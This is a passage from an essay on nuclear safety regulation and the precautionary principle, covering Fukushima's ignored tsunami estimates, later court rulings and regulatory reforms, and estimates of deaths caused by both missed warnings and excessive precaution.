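Progress has been slower than planned. The Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the recommendations by September (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). The government's clarification of its risk definitions was more than 90 days late. ONR has meanwhile published a policy confirming that the law does not prescribe relevant good practice. It is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, and the final version is expected in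 December 2026 (nuclear-news, 2026, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*).

In November 2026 industry leaders and regulators sent the Chancellor a joint reply promising a change of culture. They warned that Britain's energy security would suffer without urgent reform, according to nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026). Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex disagree, arguing in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government has played down the safety risks and never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives.

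### Predictions and the historical record

The world's nuclear power stations have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, counting each reactor's years separately. They have had three severe core-damage accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactor cores melted. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core per 4,000.

If every reactor had exactly met the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of accidents would be two, and the chance of three or more would be about one in three. The record is therefore compatible with the benchmark. But many operators calculate lower figures for their own plants, some around 1 in 50,000. If that were the true average, the chance of three or more accidents would be just under 1 per cent.

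Three accidents are too few for a precise estimate. A 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 24,000, which includes Rasmussen's 1 in 17,000. The figures also combine very different reactors, and operators have corrected many of the weaknesses that caused the accidents. Defenders of the lower estimates can reasonably say that Chernobyl's design was unusually dangerous, but they cannot exclude every accident this way, because each can be traced afterwards to some special weakness. The count also omits smaller partial melts, such as the one at Fermi 1.

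Individual estimates can also be unstable. An older report by the Union of Concerned Scientists compares Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, then recalculated and reduced the difference to a factor of two.

Manufacturers have also produced implausibly low figures. Around 1970, General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Independent experts estimated that chance at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and a manufacturing defect shared by the shutdown relays at a West German reactor had already disabled them. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey, built by another manufacturer, failed twice in four days, and operators had to shut the reactor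 down by hand both times.

### Hazards left out of the model

PRA covers some causes of accidents much better than others. Analysts have good data on pumps but little on the largest earthquakes, and they can't use a failure rate to predict when somebody will attack a plant. They can estimate how often an operator will miss a step in a procedure, but they can't anticipate every mistaken action that might seem sensible in a crisis. The NRC's commissioners agreed in 1990 that plant management is vital to safety and that nobody can quantify it in the same way as equipment failures.

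Leaving a hazard out of the model has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Suppose a flood reaches the plant in the event tree once in 5,000 years and disables both cooling systems. The true frequency of core damage is then about 1 in 4,500 a year, more than twice the NRC's benchmark. If the analyst leaves out the flood because the records are too short to estimate its frequency, the calculated figure stays at 1 in 50,000 a year, and the plant appears to meet the benchmark comfortably.

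This can happen even when the operator is honest. The operator usually commissions the analysis, and it is easy to postpone a hazard that is hard to include because reliable data are lacking. Operating experience may never reveal the omission, because a reactor could run for its whole life without a flood that occurs on average once in 5,000 years.

A regulator can reduce the problem by specifying which hazards the analysis must cover and having independent experts check it. When a hazard's frequency can't be credibly estimated, the regulator can still require protection against it. The separate target for the containment also helps. The advisory committee wanted limits on both core damage and releases because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it hard to show that core melts would be much rarer than once in 10,000 years.

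Japanese operators assessed the risks of their reactors in the 1990s. They calculated the danger from equipment failures inside the plants but not from tsunamis.

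## Reopening old decisions: Fukushima and the rules that followed

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) left tsunamis out of its risk calculations, but it had an official wave height, dating from the 1960s, for its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Between 2002 and 2011, government seismologists, a TEPCO subsidiary and academic researchers all produced evidence that a much larger wave was possible, but TEPCO barely altered the plant.

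### From 3 metres to 15

When TEPCO applied to build the plant in 1966, it assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the highest on record at a nearby port, which an earthquake in Chile had caused in 1960. The company cut down a coastal bluff and put Units 1 to 4 on ground 10 metres above sea level, with most of their emergency generators in basements. The margin of almost 7 metres depended on a short local record being a reliable guide to future tsunamis.

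In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating tsunamis, based mainly on the largest known earthquakes along each stretch of coast. TEPCO applied it, got a tsunami height of 5.7 metres, and raised some pump motors. An IAEA mission later found that TEPCO had done this voluntarily and that the regulator never reviewed the work, according to a passage quoted in Greenpeace's *후쿠시마의 교훈* ("Lessons from Fukushima").

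That July, a government assessment pointed to a much greater danger. Seismologists at the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, of a kind that raises unusually large tsunamis, could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. They put the chance within 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and 6 per cent for any particular stretch. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake would do at Fukushima. TEPCO resisted, and NISA dropped the request.

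In 2006 NISA told companies to recheck their old plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. TEPCO had to decide whether to use the 2002 assessment. In 2008 a subsidiary calculated that the earthquake described in that assessment could send water up to 15.7 metres above sea level at the southern end of the site. Staff told Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, that a barrier against such a wave would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. In July he asked the civil engineers' society to study whether the estimate was appropriate, and ordered no protection in the meantime.

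A researcher had also sent TEPCO a draft paper on the Jogan tsunami, which struck the same coast in 869. According to Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO made its own calculation of such a wave in December 2008. NISA heard about the research in February 2009. That June, the tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura asked a government panel why TEPCO had not dealt with Jogan at all. TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, at a meeting that lasted about 40 minutes.

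| Date | Basis of the figure | Height above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest wave on record nearby | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Government's 2002 earthquake assessment | 15.7 m |
| 2008 | Repeat of the Jogan tsunami | About 9 m |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer data | 6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | Flood marks around Units 1 to 4 | 11.5 to 15.5 m |

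The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck four days after that meeting, at 14:46. It cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency generators started as planned. TEPCO first reported that the largest tsunami wave passed a gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore at about 15:35, but its *Arrival times of tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station site* explains that the gauge's clock may have been wrong. The water flooded generators, switchboards and batteries. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators kept supplying power. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground near Unit 6. That generator saved Units 5 and 6, but the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

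Official investigators blamed human failures as well as the tsunami. A 2012 report by NAIIC, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from the government's separate Investigation Committee, found that both TEPCO and NISA had prepared insufficiently for tsunamis and severe accidents. The IAEA's 2015 report, as quoted by the International Business Times, adds that TEPCO took no interim measures after its tsunami estimates rose and that NISA did not require it to act promptly. The report attributes this partly to a belief, reinforced over decades, that Japanese plants were already robust enough.

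### Was the warning strong enough to act on?

The 2008 estimate easily passes COMEST's test of plausibility. It came from applying a standard method to an assessment by the government's own seismologists. The potential harm was also grave. In 2006, a study group that included NISA and TEPCO had found that a wave one metre above ground level at Unit 5 could knock out all the unit's power, and engineers knew that a reactor's fuel can melt without cooling.

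The case also met COMEST's further conditions. The uncertainty was considerable, since the experts disagreed about whether such an earthquake could occur off Fukushima. Research would not resolve it soon, because the civil engineers' study was due to run until 2012. No one could postpone protection until the danger became clear, because a tsunami arrives with less than an hour's warning.

TEPCO could also have justified action on cost. The cleanup at Fukushima Daiichi will cost an estimated 22 trillion yen, according to The Independent's *World’s largest nuclear plant restarts for first time since Fukushima meltdown*. If a barrier cost 50 billion yen and worked, it would have been worth building at any chance of disaster above 0.23 per cent. The seismologists' estimate of a 6 per cent chance of the earthquake in 30 years implies about 4 per cent over 20 more years of operation. A manager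 who thought their assessment had only a one in ten chance of being right would still have faced a 0.4 per cent chance of the earthquake. The calculation leaves out every cost except the cleanup, but it also assumes that any such earthquake would flood the plant, whereas 15.7 metres was the result for an unfavourable location.

It was reasonable for Muto to ask specialists to check the surprising 2008 result, but much less reasonable to leave the generators unprotected while they did so. TEPCO describes the 2008 work as a trial calculation, made to help it decide how to handle the seismologists' opinion. The seismologists had graded their confidence in the probability as low, and the government's disaster-planning council had not adopted their scenario for that coast. The accepted standard was the civil engineers' method, which gave about 6 metres.

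A barrier started in July 2008 would not have been ready by March 2011. Watertight doors, or spare batteries and a generator on the hill behind the plant, would have cost far less, taken less time and helped against a wave of almost any height. At Tokai Daini, about 110 kilometres down the coast, another company had raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres after Ibaraki prefecture published a new tsunami estimate. Workers had not finished sealing the wall when a wave of about 5.4 metres arrived. One of the three emergency generators lost its cooling, but the other two kept running and the reactor shut down safely.

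### What the courts have held

Japanese judges have been less willing than the investigators to hold anyone responsible. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in four class actions that the state was not liable to people displaced by the accident. CNIC's *News Watch* reports that in three of them the court overturned a high court judgment against the government. The majority relied on causation more than foreseeability. They reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act, TEPCO would have built a sea wall to fit the 2008 estimate. The real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction, so it would probably have flooded the plant anyway. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the government could have required watertight buildings as well.

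Courts have since followed the majority. The Tokyo High Court used the same argument about a sea wall when it cleared the state in a later case, according to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine more class actions in January 2026. In September the Osaka District Court found that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident, though it ordered TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs about 90 million yen in total, according to 张 (2026), *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*. On 16 October the Sendai High Court rejected a claim against the state by residents of Tsushima, a district that remains almost entirely closed. The residents plan to appeal, according to *故郷きれいにして返せ* (2026) in the Communist Party newspaper しんぶん赤旗.

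Cases against TEPCO's managers dealt more directly with what they could have foreseen. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, or about $90 billion. The court found that the 2002 assessment had "considerable scientific reliability" and called Muto's delay unforgivable, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The judges thought the company could have made its main buildings watertight in about two years.

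The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment in June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). It also held that the seismologists' predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate measures (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had finalized the criminal acquittals of Muto and another executive, Ichiro Takekuro. It too called a tsunami of that size unforeseeable, Newsday reports.

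A court has good reason to ask for strong evidence that people should have known better before it sends someone to prison or makes four people pay $90 billion, but a regulator doesn't need evidence that strong to require watertight doors. If NISA had waited for data as "pressing" as the High Court wanted, it would have acted only once seismologists had largely settled their dispute. COMEST's definition is meant to prevent that kind of delay.

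### Ten-yearly reviews and stress tests

Most countries with nuclear power require a periodic safety review, usually every ten years. The operator compares the whole plant, including its equipment, staffing and surrounding hazards, with current standards and knowledge. It then proposes improvements, and the regulator decides which ones the operator must make to keep the plant running. After the third review of Fessenheim 1, on the Rhine, France's regulator let the reactor run for another decade on condition that its owner, EDF, thickened the concrete floor that would have to hold molten fuel in a meltdown. EDF finished the work in 2013.

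Japan had ten-yearly reviews too, but regulators did not use them to reopen assumptions about natural hazards. According to the IAEA's 2015 report, Japanese practice fell short of other countries' in both periodic reviews and the re-evaluation of hazards. Less than three years passed between TEPCO's calculation and the tsunami, so even a good ten-yearly review might have missed the warning. Operators should therefore also have a duty to report new evidence of danger when they find it, and regulators should have the power to act on it at once.

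Within weeks of the accident, European governments created a one-off review known as the "stress tests". Operators first had to recheck how severe an earthquake or flood their plants could withstand. They then had to assume the loss of all electrical power, or of all means of removing heat, regardless of cause or likelihood, and calculate how long it would take for the fuel to be damaged. National regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports.

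This method suits conditions of ignorance because it identifies a plant's cliff edges without an estimate of how likely the plant is to reach them. It also exposed ordinary neglect. In October 2012, the European Commission reported that operators had not applied current standards for calculating earthquake risk at 54 of the 145 reactors checked and flood risk at 62. It estimated that improvements would cost between €30 million and €200 million per reactor.

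The reviewers could not order any of these improvements, so the results depended on each national regulator. France's was among the most demanding. It required every plant to have a "hardened core" of equipment that could survive hazards well beyond the design basis. This equipment included an extra diesel generator for each reactor. EDF also set up a rapid-response force to bring pumps and power supplies to a plant in an emergency within 24 hours. The last of the new generators entered service in early 2021, ten years after the accident.

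### The American orders and the backfit rule

In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every nuclear power plant to prepare for a long loss of power caused by an event outside its design basis. Operators must first rely on installed equipment such as batteries, then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site. They can then draw on two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which can deliver more equipment within about 24 hours. The strategy doesn't depend on predicting the event, although the portable equipment has to survive it.

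An order like this is a backfit, a new safety requirement for a plant that is already licensed. The NRC's backfit rule, which it revised in 1988, protects licence holders from constant changes. The agency must normally show that a backfit would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. It does not have to show this if the change is necessary for adequate protection or brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements. The NRC issued its order on portable equipment under the adequate-protection exception.

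Without that exception, a great deal depends on how often analysts expect the hazard to occur. Suppose a flood barrier costs $30 million, the plant will run for another 30 years, and a flood without the barrier would cause $100 billion of harm. Leaving aside the usual discount for future losses, the test gives these results:

| Estimated frequency of the flood | Expected loss avoided | Does the barrier pass? |
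|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 years | $600 million | Yes |
| Once in 50,000 years | $60 million | Yes |
| Once in 200,000 years | $15 million | No |
| Omitted from the analysis | $0 | No |

For a rare flood, honest experts could defend any of the first three frequencies. Under the backfit rule, the regulator must produce the evidence, so the plant tends to stay as it is if the experts can't agree. This reverses the burden of proof that the company bore when it applied for its licence. The test also becomes harder to pass as a plant ages. If the plant had only ten years left to run, a barrier against the once-in-50,000-years flood would avoid an expected loss of $20 million and fail the test.

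The rule is defensible because a company that has spent billions of dollars in reliance on a licence needs some stability, and an unrestrained regulator could require endless small improvements. But the test can exclude measures that mainly protect against hazards nobody can quantify. After Fukushima, NRC staff recommended filters on the emergency vents of 31 American reactors with containments similar to those that failed in Japan. The filters' calculated benefits were less than their cost, so the staff also appealed to defence in depth. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013 and abandoned the idea in 2015.

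The NRC had also told operators to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards, and at most sites at least one kind of flood exceeded the design basis. Its staff drafted a permanent rule requiring the portable equipment to withstand the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority thought the staff had not justified it for every plant under the backfit rule and preferred to handle the new hazards site by site. The minority objected that the NRC was abandoning a central lesson of Fukushima, since operators now knew of larger hazards but no general rule required them to prepare.

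### Japan: new standards for old plants

Before 2011, Japanese regulators had no clear legal power to make a licensed plant meet a newer standard. They mostly relied on informal guidance, which companies could delay acting on, as TEPCO did with its tsunami check. The Diet changed the law in 2012 and replaced NISA with the more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA's new standards took effect in July 2013 and apply to both old and new plants. Every reactor then needed a new review before it could restart, and its operator had to show that the reactor met the standards.

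Under these rules, operators must recalculate the largest earthquake and tsunami that could hit their site, protect vital equipment from flooding, and prepare for a core melt. TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on the opposite coast from Fukushima, now has a sea wall 15 metres above sea level, devices to prevent hydrogen explosions and several backup power sources, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). The rules have no cost-benefit test that would exempt operators who find the upgrades too expensive, and several companies have closed old reactors instead.

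The NRA has also enforced its standards against running reactors. It gave operators five years to build backup control facilities in case of terrorist attacks. Kyushu Electric missed the deadline at its Sendai plant in south-western Japan, and in March 2020 it had to shut down a reactor that had been operating normally since its restart.

### The fault under Tsuruga 2

The 2013 standards forbid putting buildings that are important to safety on top of an active fault. Engineers can strengthen a building against shaking, but they have no reliable way to protect pipes and cables if the ground beneath it splits. The NRA treats a fault as active if the operator cannot rule out movement in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. If the geological record for that period is unclear, the operator must examine the past 400,000 years.

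Tsuruga 2, on the Sea of Japan coast, began operating in 1987. An expert panel concluded in 2013 that a fracture zone under the reactor was probably active. The owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, disagreed and applied in 2015 to restart the reactor. In 2020 the NRA discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its borehole records. The regulator twice suspended its review over unreliable data.

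By 2024 the dispute concerned a fault called K, about 300 metres north of the reactor building. The company had to show either that K had not moved within the relevant period or that it did not continue under the reactor. It argued that undisturbed sediment above K was old enough to rule out movement in that period, and that K differed in direction and composition from the faults under the reactor, so it could not be connected to them. The NRA found that the company had not dated the sediment reliably and had not excluded a connection. On 13 November 2024 it refused the application, its first refusal under the 2013 standards.

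The NRA did not establish that an active fault runs under Tsuruga 2. Suppose a geologist thought there was a 30 per cent chance that K is active and, independently, a 30 per cent chance that it reaches the reactor. The chance of both would be 9 per cent. The site would probably be safe from this danger, but the reactor would still fail the safety review. If such a fault moved once in 10,000 years, the chance of a break under the building would be about 1 in 110,000 a year, well below the NRC's core damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year.

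The Japanese rule is therefore much stricter than a rule based on estimated risk. Regulators can apply it without invented figures like these, which no geologist could defend for K, but a harmless site can fail for lack of evidence, especially if builders have dug away the sediment that would have settled the question. Operators can still meet the standard. In 2023 the NRA accepted that the faults under Shika 2, another reactor on that coast, were inactive, although an earlier expert panel had suspected they were active. The operator had shown that old mineral veins ran across the faults unbroken. Japan Atomic Power can likewise collect more evidence and apply again.

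At Tsuruga, the operator had to persuade the regulator of its interpretation. Residents who ask a court to stop a reactor face nearly the opposite burden. Jiji Press' *伊方原発差し止め認めず* reports that in February 2026 a court in Iwakuni rejected a claim by 162 people against the Ikata 3 reactor because it found no concrete danger to their lives or health. They feared a nearby fault and an eruption of Mount Aso, about 130 kilometres away. The judge held that the operator's finding of no active fault close to the site was "not unreasonable".

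### Restarts since 2015

Fifteen of Japan's 33 usable reactors have restarted since the accident. The latest, in January 2026, was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, the first reactor TEPCO has restarted since Fukushima. It had passed its safety review in 2017, but the NRA barred it from operating in 2021 over serious security failings and lifted the ban in 2023. The governor of Niigata prefecture approved the restart only in November 2025. The government wants nuclear power to supply 20 per cent of electricity by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10 per cent. This would require most of the 33 reactors, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). Hokkaido Electric expects to restart its Tomari plant in 2027.

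The NRA's strict standard of proof still depends on data the applicant collects. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have understated the shaking an earthquake could cause at its Hamaoka plant, south-west of Tokyo. *原子力発電所マップ2026* (2026) describes this as manipulation of the data behind the plant's earthquake design, and reports that someone at the company apparently overwrote data after the NRA began investigating. On 14 September Chubu withdrew its application to restart Hamaoka 3 and 4, and its president and chairman announced their resignations, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

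## What too little and too much precaution have cost

Japan has burned more gas and coal while its reactors have been idle, and air pollution from those fuels kills people. Researchers have tried, with varying success, to measure both these losses and the losses from missed warnings.

### Asbestos: a century of warnings

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was damaging workers' lungs. Under a microscope its particles looked like jagged glass. Her warning achieved little, according to *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 report. In 1899 a London doctor saw a 33-year-old man who said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the story, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.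 Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

Britain's first health study of the asbestos industry, published in 1930, found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of 363 workers and in two-thirds of those with at least twenty years' service. The government introduced dust regulations the next year, but it had brought only two prosecutions by 1968, and the rules did not cover people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Five years later, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can develop after only a few months' exposure.

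Britain banned all asbestos in 1999. The United States banned the last type it still imported in 2024, 126 years after Deane's report. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* dates the start of scientific understanding of the harm to that report.

The diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, which helps to explain the delay. Factories gradually became less dusty, so managers could always say that the sick had worked in earlier, dustier conditions and that current workers were safe. Nobody could disprove this for another few decades. Managers and workers also pointed to healthy pensioners who had spent their lives in the industry, and overlooked the colleagues who had died before retirement.

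Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands that estimated the effects of delay in the Netherlands, which did not ban asbestos until 1993. The Dutch government expected 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030, and costs of 67 billion guilders. According to the study, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of those people and saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, and the price of substitutes would have to be subtracted from the saving. But American oil refineries had used mineral wool as insulation since the 1940s, so a substitute was already available for some uses.

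By 1965, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, so a ban then would have been prevention rather than precaution, and the Dutch estimate measures what was lost by ignoring established evidence. The argument for precaution depends more on the earlier decades, when inspectors had good reason to suspect a hazard but hardly any statistics. Strict dust control in 1910, aimed only at asbestosis, would also have prevented many cancers that nobody yet connected with asbestos, a benefit the Dutch estimate does not include.

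### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The case studies in the European Environment Agency's 2001 report all covered missed warnings, so they could not show how often precaution is mistaken. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they thought suitable. Across the 34 case studies in that report and its 2013 sequel, the agency counts only five in which governments took precautionary action, including France's 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho.

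For the sequel, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for the missing cases. They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and reports. Following the definition in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), they counted a false alarm as genuine only if an authority had regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

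| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine false alarms were American restrictions on irradiated food, extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected, and a swine flu vaccination campaign in 1976. The campaign began after a new strain infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine.

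The epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. It affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The campaign cost the federal government over $100 million, and the lawsuits probably cost about the same. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Some of his colleagues rejected the idea in private because they thought distribution would take too long, and the committee never properly discussed it.

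Hansen and Tickner found four genuine false alarms among 88 cases and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Those figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because the cases came from complaints about precaution, which are not a representative sample of precautionary rules. If the 32 unsettled cases and the 11 that nobody regulated are excluded, 4 of the remaining 45 are genuine false alarms, or about 9 per cent. They accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their study counts monosodium glutamate as a real risk, for example, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts.

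Their definition also excludes an excessive response to a genuine danger. Nuclear power appears on the list twice, once by name and once as Three Mile Island. Hansen and Tickner reject the complaint about nuclear power partly because critics had overlooked its cost and waste. That does not settle whether countries have accepted too many deaths from other causes, or spent too much money, to avoid the dangers of radiation.

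### Deaths from the Fukushima evacuation

About 150,000 people left their homes because of the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. Fukushima prefecture has since certified more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", a category for people who survived the earthquake and tsunami but died later from stress, interrupted medical care or bad living conditions. Nobody died of radiation sickness, though the government has attributed one worker's fatal lung cancer to radiation.

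Local panels certify these deaths so that families can receive condolence money, and do not apply the standards of a medical study. Some of the dead had lost their homes to the tsunami and would have had to move anyway. But a comparison with neighbouring Miyagi prefecture suggests that the nuclear evacuation caused most of the deaths. The earthquake and tsunami killed about six times as many people outright in Miyagi as in Fukushima, yet Miyagi has certified fewer than 1,000 related deaths.

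The oldest and frailest people were at greatest risk. Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied 328 residents evacuated from five nursing homes near the plant and found that their death rate was 2.7 times as high as before the disaster. The change ranged from no clear increase at one home to nearly a tripling at another. The distance travelled made little difference, so the care residents received during and after the move probably mattered more.

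Murakami and colleagues (2015) compared this harm with the radiation risk for 184 residents and 191 staff at three homes. They estimated that the hurried evacuation led to the loss of 11,000 person-days of life. The loss would have been about 5,800 if people had stayed and received a dose of 100 millisieverts, and 27 if the evacuation had been properly prepared. The comparison's main weakness is that it relies on hindsight. On 12 March 2011 officials could not have known that doses would stay in this range, because nobody knew how much radioactive material would escape.

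Moving most people away was therefore a reasonable precaution, but it was unreasonable to send bedridden patients on long bus journeys without enough medical staff. Prosecutors later linked 44 deaths to the evacuation of Futaba Hospital and a nearby care home. Officials could have kept such patients indoors until ambulances and hospital beds were ready. The case for keeping people away weakened once scientists had measured the contamination, but some districts stayed closed for years. Waddington and colleagues (2017) weighed the cost of relocation against the life expectancy it saved and concluded that long-term relocation after Fukushima was not justified.

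### Japan's shutdown and winter deaths

As Japan's other reactors shut down one by one after the Fukushima accident, electricity companies bought fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examined whether people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes properly.

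The researchers combined figures on electricity prices, consumption, weather and deaths for 21 cities with about 28 per cent of Japan's population. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, so the researchers could check whether deaths in very cold weather had increased most where prices had. They estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths in these cities between 2011 and 2014. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,600.

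Neidell and colleagues concluded that the price rise had killed more people than the accident. They compared their estimate with an early count of 1,232 evacuation deaths. That count has since almost doubled, so their conclusion now holds only if their result applies beyond the 21 cities.

A weakness of the method is that the government was urging people to save electricity at the same time as prices changed, with different targets for different regions. He and Tanaka (2023) found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. If the campaigns also discouraged heating, Neidell and colleagues may have blamed prices for some deaths that the campaigns caused, though the shutdown would still be responsible for the deaths from both causes.

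The shutdown may also have prevented accidents, which must be weighed against these deaths. Fifty reactors could have run for at most 200 reactor-years between 2011 and 2014. At the historical rate of one severe accident per 6,700 reactor-years, the chance of another was about 3 per cent. If another accident had also led to 2,300 deaths, the shutdown prevented about 70 deaths on average. Even if poor tsunami defences made Japan's reactors ten times as dangerous as average, it prevented about 700, still below the estimate for the 21 cities. The calculation leaves out contaminated land and the possibility of a much worse accident near Tokyo, but the expected harm from these would have to be very large to reverse the result.

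### Germany's phase-out

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the effect of the closures up to 2019. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict each power station's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then compared its predictions with and without the closures (Deschenes, 2022, *Out of phase*).

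Jarvis and colleagues found that coal-fired power and imports replaced most of the electricity lost when Germany closed its nuclear plants, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier draft estimated a total of $12.2 billion and 1,100 deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, another analysis of hourly data, also found that the closures increased avoidable carbon emissions.

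The wide range reflects uncertainty about how pollution spreads, how many people it kills and what value to put on a life. Such estimates usually assume that extra pollution does harm even where the air is fairly clean. The linear no-threshold model makes a similar assumption about radiation, so anyone who rejects that model but accepts the German death toll needs to explain why the two cases differ.

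The result depends most on what the closures are compared with. Jarvis and colleagues compare them with a Germany in which the reactors kept running. But a 2002 law had already scheduled the older reactors to close within a few years, and parliament did not postpone this until 2010. Compared with the 2002 timetable, the decision after Fukushima cost less.

Germany's reactor closures would still be hard to justify by the accidents they prevented. Ten reactors had closed by 2019. At the historical rate, ten reactors would have a severe accident about once in 670 years. For the closures to be worth even €3 billion a year on that basis, such an accident would have to cost about €2 trillion, more than ten times the estimated cleanup bill at Fukushima Daiichi. The closures also avoided some radioactive waste, though Germany still has to store the waste the reactors had already produced.

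### Did safety rules make reactors unaffordable?

Rules that discourage companies from building reactors could do more harm than closing existing ones. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009, assuming that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity. If unnecessary rules made many more reactors uncompetitive, the additional deaths from air pollution could exceed the deaths from all nuclear accidents so far.

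In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that constantly changing regulations had quadrupled the cost of an American nuclear plant, apart from inflation. By his figures, new rules during the 1970s increased the steel needed for a given output by 41 per cent, concrete by 27 per cent, piping by 50 per cent and electrical cable by 36 per cent. Those increases are far too small to quadruple the cost. Cohen attributed much of the rest to labour and delay, because builders had to redo finished work when a rule changed and pay interest on their loans in the meantime.

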